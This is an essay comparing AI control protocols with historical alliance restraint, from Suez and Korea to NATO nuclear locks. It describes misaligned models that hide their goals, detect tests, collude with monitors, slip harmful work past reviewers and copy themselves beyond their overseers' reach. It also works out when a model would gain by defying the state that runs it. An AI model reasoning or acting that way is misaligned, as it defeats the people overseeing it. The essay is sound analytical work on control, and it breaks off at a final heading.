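# AI control protocols compared with alliance restraint, and how they would hold up in war

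## Untrusted AI models, control protocols and alliance restraint

An AI control protocol is a standing arrangement meant to prevent an AI model from causing serious harm, even if the model is trying to. Companies and governments need such protocols when they want to use a model whose goals they cannot verify. States have long had a similar problem with their allies. A state may need an ally's army and still fear what the ally will do with it. Alliance restraint is a state's effort to stop an ally from taking a military step the ally favours.

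In both AI control and alliance restraint, one party depends on a partner it fears and has to decide how much freedom to allow it. That decision is hardest for a faction (a state, government, company or armed side that competes with a rival), because caution gives the rival an advantage.

### Why a faction would use a model it suspects

A common reason to trust a model is that it is too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI company Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe this as an argument developers can make for a system's safety, but warn that it may soon stop applying. They also expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens. A faction's most capable model is therefore likely to be the one it has least reason to trust.

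An untrusted model is a capable model that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and that may hide this. A trusted model is usually weaker, but its users are confident that it is not working against them.

A faction without rivals could use its trusted model and study the untrusted one for as long as it liked. A faction with a rival close behind may believe that it cannot wait. *AI 2027* describes this pressure in a fictional race to build superhuman AI. By August 2027, China is two months behind the leading American company, and its AI systems speed up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 in America. White House officials believe that they must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically. The President asks whether it is safe to connect the systems to military command networks, and officials agree with the company on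 an emergency shutdown system for its data centres. In September, the company has a new model, Agent-4, which is misaligned. Its predecessor, Agent-3, oversees it, but this becomes harder as Agent-4 improves.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in which two competitors are only one month behind the leader. Scenarios like these show how officials could see the danger and still think that stopping was more dangerous, but they are not evidence of what a government would do.

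Some real officials have explicitly put speed first. On 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) sent its commanders a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth doesn't define "alignment" in that sentence and may have meant something looser than AI researchers do, but he clearly ranks the risk of moving too slowly higher.

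Civilian developers face a milder form of the same pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage influences decisions about where to use AI, and users may be tempted to cut safeguards that are costly or slow. Shah and colleagues add that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much, which is a reason a faction could easily turn into an excuse.

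### Misalignment, alignment and control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways a model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

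The coin experiment shows a fault that anyone can see, but a faction has more to fear from a model that behaves well whenever someone checks. Researchers disagree about how likely such a model is. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report growing evidence from controlled experiments of behaviour that undermines human control. They also report that models can now often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates most components of a loss of control as only weakly plausible on present evidence, but advises policymakers to treat that rating as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. A faction would probably have to choose without proof either way, since its experts could have good reasons to suspect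 a model and never catch it doing anything wrong.

There are two ways to respond to the suspicion, alignment and control. An aligned model does not try to do harm, while effective control makes a model fail if it does try. A bank takes both approaches with its staff when it looks for honest cashiers and also counts the tills. In *Our priority research areas*, the British government's AI Security Institute asks researchers how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent such actions even when a system may attempt them.

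Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. Developers first train the model to pursue the intended goals. In case that training has failed, they also treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee with a valid pass who may be working for someone else. They limit what the model can access, log its actions, and watch for anything unusual.

"Control" also has wider meanings. Casper and Mindermann use it for any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention to correct it. In *Position* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents stay governable in use, control means that a system obeys stop signals and explicit authority. The paper's tests show that agents with alignment training and added guardrails can still fail to do so. The narrower sense matters more for a faction that suspects its model, because that sense assumes the model may be working against the people in charge.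 The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* uses the narrower sense, defining control protocols as safety measures that hold up against intentional subversion by an AI system.

Alignment remains necessary even with control protocols. The same institute does not expect control methods to work reliably beyond a certain level of capability, because human auditors would no longer be able to judge what the model has done. A protocol therefore helps only temporarily, while the model's advantage over its overseers is limited, though a faction in a war may think that is enough.

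### Trusted monitoring, untrusted monitoring and control evaluations

In trusted monitoring, a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger, untrusted one and passes suspicious cases to people. The trusted model can check far more than people could. The protocol works only if the trusted model detects harmful work often enough and the people have the time and skill to judge the cases they receive.

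In untrusted monitoring, one untrusted model checks another, and the people in charge take measures to stop the two from colluding. A monitor colludes when it cooperates with the party it watches against those who set up the monitoring, for instance by not reporting a bad action. The advantage of this method is that the monitor can be about as capable as the model it watches, but it works only if the measures prevent collusion.

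A control evaluation tests a protocol before anyone relies on it. A red team of people or systems plays the part of a hostile model and tries to defeat the protocol. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sketches how a developer might argue from such a test, using three claims: the red team brought out what the model can really do, the safeguards work at least as well in use as they did in the test, and the developer was cautious in using the test results to predict how the safeguards would perform in use.

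The difficulty with untrusted monitoring is already practical. Casper and Mindermann write that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes AI control as a field in its infancy.

*Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers layer several imperfect safeguards, so that a later one may catch what an earlier one missed. But each layer has drawbacks. The paper notes a trade-off between safety and usefulness when developers keep a model from acquiring risky abilities, since those abilities are often also the valuable ones. Monitoring also makes a system less useful, because it takes up reviewers' time, delays good work along with bad, and sometimes blocks harmless work. These drawbacks are an ordinary part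 of business in peacetime, but in a war an hour's delay can lead to deaths.

### Alliance restraint

Pressman (2012), in *Warring Friends*, studies how states use alliances to keep a partner from taking risky military action, a less familiar purpose than joining forces against a third state. According to G. John Ikenberry's review in *Foreign Affairs*, Pressman examines a century of alliances in Europe and Asia and finds that the wish to restrain a partner matters as much in forming alliances as the wish for mutual protection.

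If Pressman is right, restraint is often part of an alliance from the start. A state can decide to ally with a dangerous partner and to restrain it at the same time. A faction makes the same kind of decision when it uses a suspected model under a control protocol.

The restrainer is the party that imposes and maintains the restraint. It may use influence, which changes what the partner chooses, or built-in limits, which reduce what the partner can do, regardless of what it chooses.

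Restraint also differs in how much it depends on particular people. A president might keep an ally from crossing a border by telephoning its prime minister whenever tension rises, but this works only while the president stays in office, pays attention and doesn't have a change of mind. Alternatively, the two states could store their long-range ammunition in a joint depot run day and night by a permanent staff, under a written agreement that requires officers of both states to sign for every release. This second kind of restraint is institutional, meaning that it rests on written rules, permanent staff and routines, so it keeps working when a leader is asleep, distracted or newly elected.

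Institutions do not make restraint permanent, because a government can withdraw from the agreement or order its officers to sign whatever the ally asks for. But someone has to make that decision, and the officers at the depot will know that the rule has changed. If restraint depends on a president's phone calls, the president can end it by no longer calling, which leaves much less of a trace.

A control protocol can be institutional in the same way, with rules about what the model may do and who must approve its actions, people who review flagged cases, and a routine that applies on quiet days as well as bad ones. A protocol that exists only because one careful official insists on it is closer to the telephone call.

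The comparison has limits, because an ally has its own territory, army and government, while a model may run entirely on computers that the faction owns. In that case the faction can test the model, restrict it or switch it off, which is more physical power than most restrainers have ever had over an ally. But the faction may also know less about its partner's aims. Diplomats can study an ally's history, politics and public debates, whereas the developers of an untrusted model cannot be sure that its good behaviour reflects good aims.

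### A state at war with a suspected model

The example used throughout is a state at war. Its most capable AI model looks for and repairs weaknesses in military networks. The model also drafts operational plans, including troop movements, supplies and timing, for commanders to consider. Some of the state's experts suspect that the model is misaligned but have no proof. The state also has a weaker model that it trusts, and a few reviewers with enough expertise to check difficult work. Its intelligence services believe the enemy's AI is two months behind.

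The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a setting that affect how much harm a loss of control could do. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, and permissions are the actions its users have authorised. In the example, criticality is high because the networks carry the state's orders and the plans decide where its soldiers go. The state can restrict access only a little without losing the benefit, since a model cannot defend a network it cannot reach. It could limit permissions more easily, by letting the model propose repairs and plans but requiring someone else to approve them.

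The shortage of reviewers first becomes a problem at the approval stage. Suppose the untrusted model proposes 1,000 network repairs a day and the reviewers can examine 50. The trusted model then has to choose the 50 that most need human review, and the other 950 either go ahead with only its approval or wait. A harmful change among the 950 would pass if the trusted model failed to recognise it. Each genuine repair that waits leaves a weakness that the enemy may find.

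The state could use only the trusted model and accept slower repairs and poorer plans, but it would then give up much of its lead over an enemy that, as far as it knows, will have a model comparable to the suspected one in two months. It could also use the suspected model freely and hope the suspicion is wrong. A control protocol is a middle option. For as long as the state is willing to enforce it, the state gets most of the suspected model's help, but more slowly.

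Which of the mechanisms that states have used to restrain their allies resemble the protocols this state could use to restrain untrusted AI models? And would the state keep those protocols in force throughout the war?

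## How alliances restrain a partner: influence and built-in limits

### Alliances as tools for managing partners

The historian Paul Schroeder argued before Pressman that states use alliances to hold a partner back. In a 1976 essay subtitled *Weapons of Power and Tools of Management*, he wrote that Europe's great powers after 1815 also formed alliances to manage one another, so a state might sign a treaty mainly to gain a say in what its partner did. He called such a treaty a *pactum de contrahendo*, by which he meant a pact of restraint.

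The agreement that Austria and Russia signed at Münchengrätz in 1833 gave Austria some influence over Russia. Both promised to preserve the Ottoman Empire and to act together if it collapsed. Austria had little hope of stopping a Russian army marching on Constantinople, but Russia was now obliged to consult Austria before sending one. Britain had tried something similar in 1827, when it joined Russia and France in a treaty on the Greek revolt against Ottoman rule, partly to keep Russia from acting alone. Within months the three allies had destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, and in 1828 Russia went to war with the Ottomans anyway.

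Pacts between great powers could also make war more likely. Moul (1983), in *European Great Power Pacta de Contrahendo and Interstate Imperial War, 1815-1939*, examined agreements that did not commit the partners to defend each other. A great power can attack a minor state without a rival's help, but it may need the rival to stay out, and a pact can secure that. Moul concluded that weak commitments favoured such wars and strong ones induced them. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and within a month both had invaded Poland. A state that uses a pact to restrain a partner therefore has to consider which actions the pact makes easier as well as which it prevents.

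*The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (Hwang, 2025) gives three motives for restraining an ally. A state may fear that the ally will drag it into a war, want the ally to save its strength for the common enemy, or want to keep order in a region. Hwang's examples of the third motive include the American alliances with Germany and Japan after the Second World War, through which the United States meant to restrain two former great powers. Those alliances most resemble a faction's position with a suspected model, because the Americans worried about their partners' own aims as well as the enemies those partners might provoke.

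### Suez and the use of power

Pressman (2002), in *Leashes or lemmings?*, the doctoral thesis that preceded *Warring Friends*, argues that a combination of capabilities, interests and communication explains whether restraint succeeds. He argues that restraining a friend works in much the same way as deterring an enemy, which requires a state to have the means to hurt the enemy, have enough at stake to use them, and communicate this. In his cases, this combination explains the outcome better than power alone, norms of behaviour between allies or public opinion.

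One of those cases is the Suez crisis of 1956. In July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which Britain and France had large interests. President Dwight Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, more than once that the United States opposed the use of force. Britain and France secretly went ahead anyway, arranging for Israel to attack Egypt so that they could step in as if to separate the two sides. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later.

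When warnings failed, the Americans backed a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations. The crisis had started a run on the pound, and Washington refused to support the loan Britain needed from the International Monetary Fund. It also held back emergency oil supplies after Egypt blocked the canal. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and its troops had left Egypt by the end of December.

The United States had as much power over the pound in September as in November. In Pressman's terms, restraint probably failed before the invasion because of poor communication, since British leaders do not seem to have believed that their closest ally would let the pound fall. They also hid their plan, and a restrainer that relies on influence can object only to plans it knows about.

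The reasons for the American reaction are still in dispute. Kwoun (2025), in *Friends Against Friends*, asks why a state would publicly restrain its closest allies in a crisis with a weak and isolated opponent, when it had little reason to fear escalation. Kwoun argues that the crisis had become linked to a separate disagreement within the alliance and might set a precedent for it. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable What to Make of the Suez Canal Crisis* describes how strongly concern for honour and status shaped British and French behaviour, and how France's refusal to change course affected British policy. Even between old allies, it was hard to predict who would apply pressure and who would give way.

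In another of Pressman's cases, the weaker ally restrained the stronger one. In 1954 American leaders considered intervening in Indochina to save a besieged French garrison. Leaders in Congress wanted allies, above all Britain, to take part, but Britain refused and the United States stayed out. Britain could not have stopped the Americans by force, but the Americans had made British cooperation a condition of intervening.

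### A partner that values the alliance

*To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) uses a three-player game to show how an ally's advice can change what a state does in a crisis. A challenger demands something from a target, such as a strip of territory. The target's ally may advise it to settle. The target then decides whether to concede or resist. If it resists against its ally's advice, it risks fighting alone and damaging the alliance.

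A simplified version shows why the advice matters. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 to the target and the challenger demands a share *x*. Conceding leaves the target with 1 − *x*. Let *w* be what the target expects from fighting, and *v* the value of the alliance it would lose by ignoring the advice. The target concedes if

1 − *x* ≥ *w* − *v*.

If the challenger demands 0.4 and fighting is worth 0.7 to the target, a target with no alliance to lose will resist, because conceding would leave it with 0.6. If the target would lose an alliance worth 0.2 by resisting, fighting is worth only 0.5, and it will concede.

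The alliance also affects the challenger, which must consider that a very large demand might bring the ally into the war. Fang and colleagues conclude that allies can influence both sides of a dispute, often in ways that lead to peace.

Their statistical evidence supported the theory, but Hwang considers their test preliminary because it did not fully separate the effect of having a powerful ally from that of having any ally. Hwang uses records of international crises from 1918 onwards to test whether states that are not major powers respond militarily less often when they have a defence pact with a major power. A response counts as military if the state relied mainly on threatening, displaying or using force, and as non-military if it relied on means such as negotiation or mediation. The analysis also accounts for relative strength, shared borders, whether both sides were democracies, trouble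 at home, and whether the crisis began with a military act.

The results were mixed. In a simple analysis of 792 responses, the effect of a major-power ally was no longer statistically significant once Hwang accounted for whether a state had any defence pact. A second analysis, which allowed for the possibility that some pairs of states are more prone to crises, did find a significant effect, though only at the 10 per cent level when Hwang compared only states with defence pacts. It covered nearly 170,000 yearly observations of pairs of states, 651 of which involved a crisis. The estimated probability of a military response was 56 per cent for states with no defence pact, 50 per cent for those with a pact but no major-power ally, and 40 per cent for those with a major-power ally. Each estimate could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

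These figures are consistent with restraint, but they do not include what allies said to each other, and a weak state with a strong protector might respond mildly because it feels safe. Individual cases are more direct evidence. In November 2010, North Korea fired about 170 shells at the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. South Korea prepared to retaliate massively, but Hwang recounts that the United States objected strongly and persuaded it to moderate its response.

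Hwang explains such compliance as an exchange in which the weaker state gives up some freedom of action for protection it can rarely get elsewhere. That may be why the effect was clearest during the Cold War, when a state that lost its patron would have struggled to find another.

### Moral hazard

Support can also embolden a partner. Economists call this moral hazard. Insured people, for example, may take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, compare a defence treaty to a car insurance policy. Like insurance policies, some treaties specify exactly what each side will provide. In 1656 France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery if an enemy attacked it, and Brandenburg promised 2,400 men and 600 horses in return.

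An ally with such a policy may drive a harder bargain with its enemies and pull its protector into a war, as many historians think Austria-Hungary did with German backing in July 1914. One remedy is to leave the promise vague, since an ally unsure of help should be more careful. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose work Benson and colleagues discuss, thought ambiguity in alliances often served this purpose.

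Benson and colleagues reply that a bolder partner can also be harder to attack. In their game, a challenger may threaten a target, which either gives in or fights. The target holds stakes worth 1, and giving in would cost it a share *x*. If it fights, the challenger wins with probability *p* and pays a cost *k*. The target pays a cost *c*, which the challenger does not know in advance, and receives aid *θ* from its ally. Giving in leaves the target with 1 − *x*, and fighting gives it 1 − *p* − *c* + *θ* on average, so it fights if

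*c* < *x* − *p* + *θ*.

More aid makes the target willing to fight at a higher cost, which is the moral hazard. But the challenger can anticipate this. If *F* is the probability that the target will fight, a threat is worthwhile for the challenger only if

*F*(*p* − *k*) + (1 − *F*)*x* > 0.

Suppose that the challenger demands half the stakes, has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war and would bear a cost of 0.5 if it fought one. The target's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without aid, the target fights 20 per cent of the time and a threat is worth 0.36 to the challenger. With aid of 0.3, the target fights 50 per cent of the time. A threat is still worth 0.15, so the challenger makes it, and the aid has only made war more likely. With aid of 0.6, the target fights 80 per cent of the time. A threat would then leave the challenger worse off, so it makes none and there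 is no crisis. In this example, a moderate amount of support is worse than none or a lot.

The reply depends on the challenger losing more from a war than it would gain. If *p* is greater than *k*, the challenger gains from fighting, and a bolder target will not deter it. Benson and colleagues therefore claim that moral hazard improves security only under some conditions. Their game also gives the challenger the first move, so it does not cover an ally that wants to start a war itself. The United States had two such allies in the early 1950s.

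### South Korea and Taiwan in 1953–54

Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, wanted to unify Korea by force. Chiang Kai-shek, who had lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to Taiwan, wanted to retake the mainland. The United States needed both men as allies against communism but feared that either might start a much larger war.

Cha (2010), in *Powerplay*, argues that Washington tried to restrain its smaller partners in East Asia by binding them more closely. He defines a "powerplay" as an alliance between unequal partners that gives the stronger one as much control as possible over the smaller one's actions. The United States preferred a joint alliance in Europe, but in East Asia it made a separate treaty with each partner. According to FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018), a review of Cha's later book, Rhee and Chiang had tried to combine their efforts, and Washington responded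 by increasing its commitments to both so that they would rely on it more.

Part of the United States' hold on South Korea was command of its army. In July 1950, less than three weeks after North Korea invaded, Rhee placed his forces under the American general who led the United Nations Command. The United States kept operational control after the fighting ended. To march north, Rhee would have had to send the order through an American general or openly break with Washington by bypassing him.

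South Korea's army also depended on the United States for fuel and ammunition. Rhee could have ordered an attack, but without American supplies his army could not have kept it going for long, whatever he wanted or had promised.

On Taiwan, Washington relied more on agreements, backed by its control of military supplies. In 1953 it withheld jet aircraft until Chiang promised to consult it before major attacks on the mainland. In December 1954 the two governments signed a defence treaty and exchanged notes on the use of force. The notes required both governments to agree before either used force from territory Chiang controlled, except in an emergency that clearly called for self-defence. Both also had to agree before forces they had built up together were moved off Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, if the move would seriously weaken the defences there.

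The notes were a form of influence, because they made clear to Chiang in advance which step would put American support at risk. They also made it harder for him to claim a misunderstanding afterwards, but they could not physically stop his ships from sailing. The US Senate used similar influence when it approved the treaty with South Korea. It stated that the United States had to help only against an external attack, so Rhee could not count on the treaty if he started a war.

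Rhee had already shown how a partner could get around American control. By June 1953 the United States was close to an armistice in Korea, and the last major dispute was about prisoners who did not want to return home. Rhee opposed any armistice that left the country divided. On 18 June, South Korean guards acting on his orders let about 25,000 North Korean prisoners out of camps run by the United Nations Command. The guards were formally part of the Command's system, but they obeyed their president. Any restraint that relies on inspectors and guards carries this risk. American control of the South Korean army was meant mainly for military operations, and Rhee could threaten the armistice without launching one.

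Rhee's defiance did not stop the two sides from signing the armistice on 27 July, but it won him concessions. The United States sent an envoy to win his cooperation, and he agreed not to obstruct the armistice in return for a defence treaty, economic aid and support for a larger army. Rewarding a partner for ending its defiance gives it a reason to defy its ally again.

Built-in limits could leave a partner less able to defend itself even when they worked. Before the Korean War, Washington refused Rhee tanks and combat aircraft, partly because it feared he would use them to attack the North. This made a southern attack less likely, but when North Korea invaded with Soviet tanks in June 1950, South Korea had no tanks of its own.

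### Influence over a model, and the case for bargains

The state at war could try influence, built-in limits or both on its suspected model.

Influence depends on what the partner wants. In the simplified version of Fang and colleagues' game, the ally's advice makes no difference if *v* is zero. The United States could count on Britain to want a stable pound and on Rhee to want American protection. The state in the example, however, does not know whether its model wants anything that the state can give or take away. A misaligned model may also have reason to lie about what it wants.

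Threats may not work well either. The weak states in Hwang's account complied because they needed their stronger ally more than it needed them. The state at war needs its model badly, since the enemy is only two months behind. It can threaten to switch the model off, but a capable model could work out how much this would hurt the state, and might doubt that the state would do it.

There is nevertheless a reasonable case for offering models bargains. A misaligned model might have goals that the state could partly satisfy at little cost, for instance by promising it some computing time after the war or by agreeing to store a copy of it instead of deleting it. Suppose that successfully defying the state is worth *V* to the model, that an attempt would succeed with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt gains it nothing. The state offers a reward *D* for honest work, and the model thinks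 the state will pay with probability *r*. The model does better by accepting if

*rD* > *qV*.

A control protocol reduces the reward needed for such a bargain, because it lowers *q*, the model's chance of getting away with defiance. If the protocol reduces *q* from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, a reward one-tenth as large is enough. Influence and built-in limits supported each other similarly in Korea. If Rhee's army could not have gone far without American supplies, he gave up less by promising not to march north.

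The state could also use offers to get information, by promising a reward to a model that admits it is misaligned and provides evidence that experts can check. The state may then get proof that its experts lack, and it loses very little if the model says nothing. The evidence would have to be good, because a model might confess falsely to collect the reward.

Holding each side to the bargain is the harder part. If Rhee had broken his word and marched north, Washington would have noticed his army moving. But the state in the example might never notice one harmful repair among the 1,000 that its model proposes each day, so it would be rewarding the model for honest work without knowing whether the model had done any.

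The model would also have reasons to doubt the state's promises. It probably could not take the state to court, and the state would need its help less after the war. Hwang cites evidence that even in alliances between states, the stronger party is more likely to break its commitments. Developers also test models in invented situations, so a model might mistake a genuine offer for another test. A state could become more credible by making small promises to its models and keeping them, but it would need to start well before a war.

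Bargains therefore seem worth trying alongside a control protocol, but they are a poor substitute for one, because the state would be relying on the honesty of a partner it suspects of dishonesty.

### Built-in limits on a model

Built-in limits carry over better because they do not require the state to know the model's goals. South Korea's fuel would have run out whatever Rhee believed. Similarly, a rule that the model can only propose changes to a network, and someone else must carry them out, applies whether the model is loyal or hostile. The state also supplies the model's computing power and network access, and can reduce either, as the United States could reduce South Korea's fuel.

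But the state would have to choose what to limit in advance, and the prisoners' release shows how easily a restrainer can miss something. A model more capable than the people who designed its protocol may find a route they did not consider. Tighter limits would leave fewer such routes but would also weaken the state's defences, as they weakened South Korea's in 1950.

The United States also knew fairly clearly what it wanted to prevent. An invasion needs troops, ships and fuel, which take time to assemble and are hard to hide, but a harmful network repair or a subtly bad supply plan by an AI model may look almost the same as good work. An ally that starts a war usually attacks someone else, while a misaligned model might act against the state that uses it.

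A control protocol would probably create more moral hazard for commanders than for the model. Commanders who believe that monitoring will catch a bad plan may give the model work they would otherwise have kept from it, much as insured drivers may take more risks. This is partly the purpose of a protocol, since the state wants more use out of the model, but it becomes dangerous when commanders think the protocol is better than it is.

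### How a model differs from a state

A state can test a model in ways it cannot test an ally. It can put copies of the model through a staged crisis thousands of times, varying one detail at a time. It can also return to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. These tests have limits because models can often tell when they are being tested, but the United States had no comparable way to check beforehand whether Rhee would release the prisoners in June 1953.

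Copying also creates risks. If a model has a harmful goal, its copies will probably share it, so a state that runs 500 copies across its military networks could see all of them act against it on the same day. Rhee's orders, by contrast, had to pass through officers who might have refused. A copy that ended up on computers outside the state's control would also be free of any limits built into the state's own computers.

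The greatest difference may be the pace of change. South Korea took decades to develop an economy and an army that made it less dependent on the United States, which handed back peacetime control of South Korean forces only in 1994. American governments had time to notice the change and adjust. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 has to oversee a more capable successor within the same year. Human reviewers would not improve that fast, and a limit strong enough for one version of a model might be too weak for the next. The state could retest the limits before using each new version, but with the enemy two months behind, a three-week test would use up about a third of the state's lead.

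## A weaker trusted monitor over a stronger partner

The guards who let prisoners out of camps in South Korea in June 1953 could have stopped the escape, but they were loyal to Rhee. Trusted monitoring avoids that problem by using a monitor whose loyalty the faction does not doubt.

Besides being loyal, the monitor must see the actions that matter, recognise the dangerous ones, and either stop them or reach someone who can. The chances of success at each step multiply, so a serious weakness in any one greatly reduces how much harm the monitor prevents. Suppose a loyal monitor sees 90 per cent of harmful actions, recognises 80 per cent of those it sees, and gets help in time for 90 per cent of those it recognises. It prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent of the harm. If the suspected model gets better at disguising its work and the monitor, though just as loyal and watchful, recognises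 only 40 per cent of the harmful actions it sees, it prevents about 32 per cent.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies twice relied on a small, loyal group to watch a stronger partner. American soldiers guarded nuclear weapons meant for allied forces, and about 20 experts in Paris monitored West German rearmament.

### American guards over nuclear weapons in Europe

In December 1957, NATO's leaders agreed to keep stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use. The allies would provide aircraft, missiles and crews. The United States would hold the warheads until war broke out and then release them to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not allow a foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon, so American soldiers had to stay with the warheads.

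NATO's military headquarters defined American custody as enough control over the weapons that nobody could get at one without permission except by force. It did not specify how much force. Americans controlled access to the weapons, while the host country's troops protected the site against outside attack.

For weapons that crews had hours to prepare, the Americans also held back a part the weapon needed to explode. In older designs this was the nuclear core. Newer designs had the core sealed inside, so the custodian kept an arming plug instead. Some missiles, such as the Thors in Britain, had to be ready too quickly for this. Launching one took two keys, and an American officer held one of them.

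Fear of a surprise attack weakened these arrangements. Soviet bombers or missiles might destroy an airfield before anyone could bring the bombs out of storage. In January 1960 the Supreme Allied Commander, General Lauris Norstad, decided to put some allied aircraft on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes with complete nuclear weapons attached. At first he authorised two aircraft per squadron. By May 1962 the normal number was four, according to *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), an order by President John F. Kennedy with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

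Norstad had a reasonable military argument, but the change removed most of what had made custody effective. A foreign pilot now only had to climb into his own aircraft, instead of breaking into a bunker and finding a missing part.

### What the Joint Committee found in 1960

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. In 1958, defence officials assured it that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles that carried them. The committee learned of the new alert only after it had begun. In November and December 1960, several members visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey.

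Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. He later recalled a West German airbase where fighter-bombers stood armed with American bombs (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). Agnew asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure. Agnew told him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it", meaning the bombs.

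The sentry was loyal and could see the aircraft, but nobody seems to have explained how to tell an authorised take-off from an unauthorised one, or what to do if he saw an unauthorised one. His only means of stopping a jet was a rifle. Although the United States was far more powerful than West Germany, he was one American facing a whole squadron on that airfield. Calling for help might not have worked either. At one base, the committee found that the staff depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris.

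A State Department summary of the committee's study shows that its members considered American custody "fictional". They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon being moved, separate American and NATO communications, and a new way of arming weapons that would prevent misuse. They also listed six options for the future, ranging from a return to full American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. One option was to continue the fictional custody.

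Practice had changed a great deal without anyone amending the law, and officials disagreed about whether the alert was legal. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the tour, thought that a guard beside an armed aircraft was roughly as good as a guard outside a bunker, but that the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought the United States had already lost exclusive custody when the bomb was loaded, and proposed changing the law. The State and Defense Departments maintained that their arrangements were lawful. They spoke of "custody", a word that does not appear in the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade foreign "possession".

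The State Department knew even less. In a memorandum of 28 February 1961, it admitted that it had received the technical details of custody only four weeks earlier. It had negotiated the agreements under which the weapons went to Europe, but these did not explain how American control would work. The previous summer, it had sent an official to inspect typical sites, but the official got no further than Paris because Norstad objected. The department warned that without regular visits the rules would probably erode, since the military would keep pressing for changes that improved readiness.

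The state at war could easily make the same mistake. Its leaders might know that a trusted model checks every network repair, but not what information that model receives or what happens when it raises an alarm. Casper and Mindermann warn that as developers hand more oversight to AI, their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. Outside evaluators have already found gaps in AI developers' monitoring of their own models.

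### Coded locks

Kennedy took office in January 1961, shortly before the committee's report reached the White House. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for locks were under way. In April 1962 Kennedy allowed the transfers to resume and ordered urgent work on the locks. On 6 June he decided to put them on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces.

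The locks became known as permissive action links. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would not work until an electromechanical lock received a preset number. Some bombs could not be fitted with such a lock quickly, so technicians would cover the arming plug's socket with a mechanical combination lock. Wiesner estimated that equipping every weapon would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The cheapest of his five options covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert.

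Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in increasing order of difficulty. It could stop a mentally ill individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon useless after an organised group or foreign power had seized it. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon, because the thief might have time to bypass the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that could destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

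A lock made up for much of what the sentry lacked. It did not depend on guessing a pilot's intentions, and it worked equally well at any hour. But anyone with the right number could arm the weapon, whatever they meant to do with it. Engineers also had to design a lock for each type of weapon. They had none yet for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front, where the danger of losing one was presumably greatest.

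People still had to decide who would hold the combinations to the locks, and Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could. If necessary, the government could even give them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore both the readiness and the lack of control that existed before the locks. An officer could therefore loosen the restraint in minutes without changing the locks themselves.

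The locks also made it easier to send more weapons. By December 1963 the United States had 60 per cent more tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe than in 1961. The increase had several causes, including earlier governments' commitments, but a president who had stopped transfers over poor control had less reason to do so once better control was coming. A safeguard can make each weapon less dangerous while the number of weapons grows. Similarly, commanders could be tempted to give a suspected model more work because it is monitored.

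### Always and never

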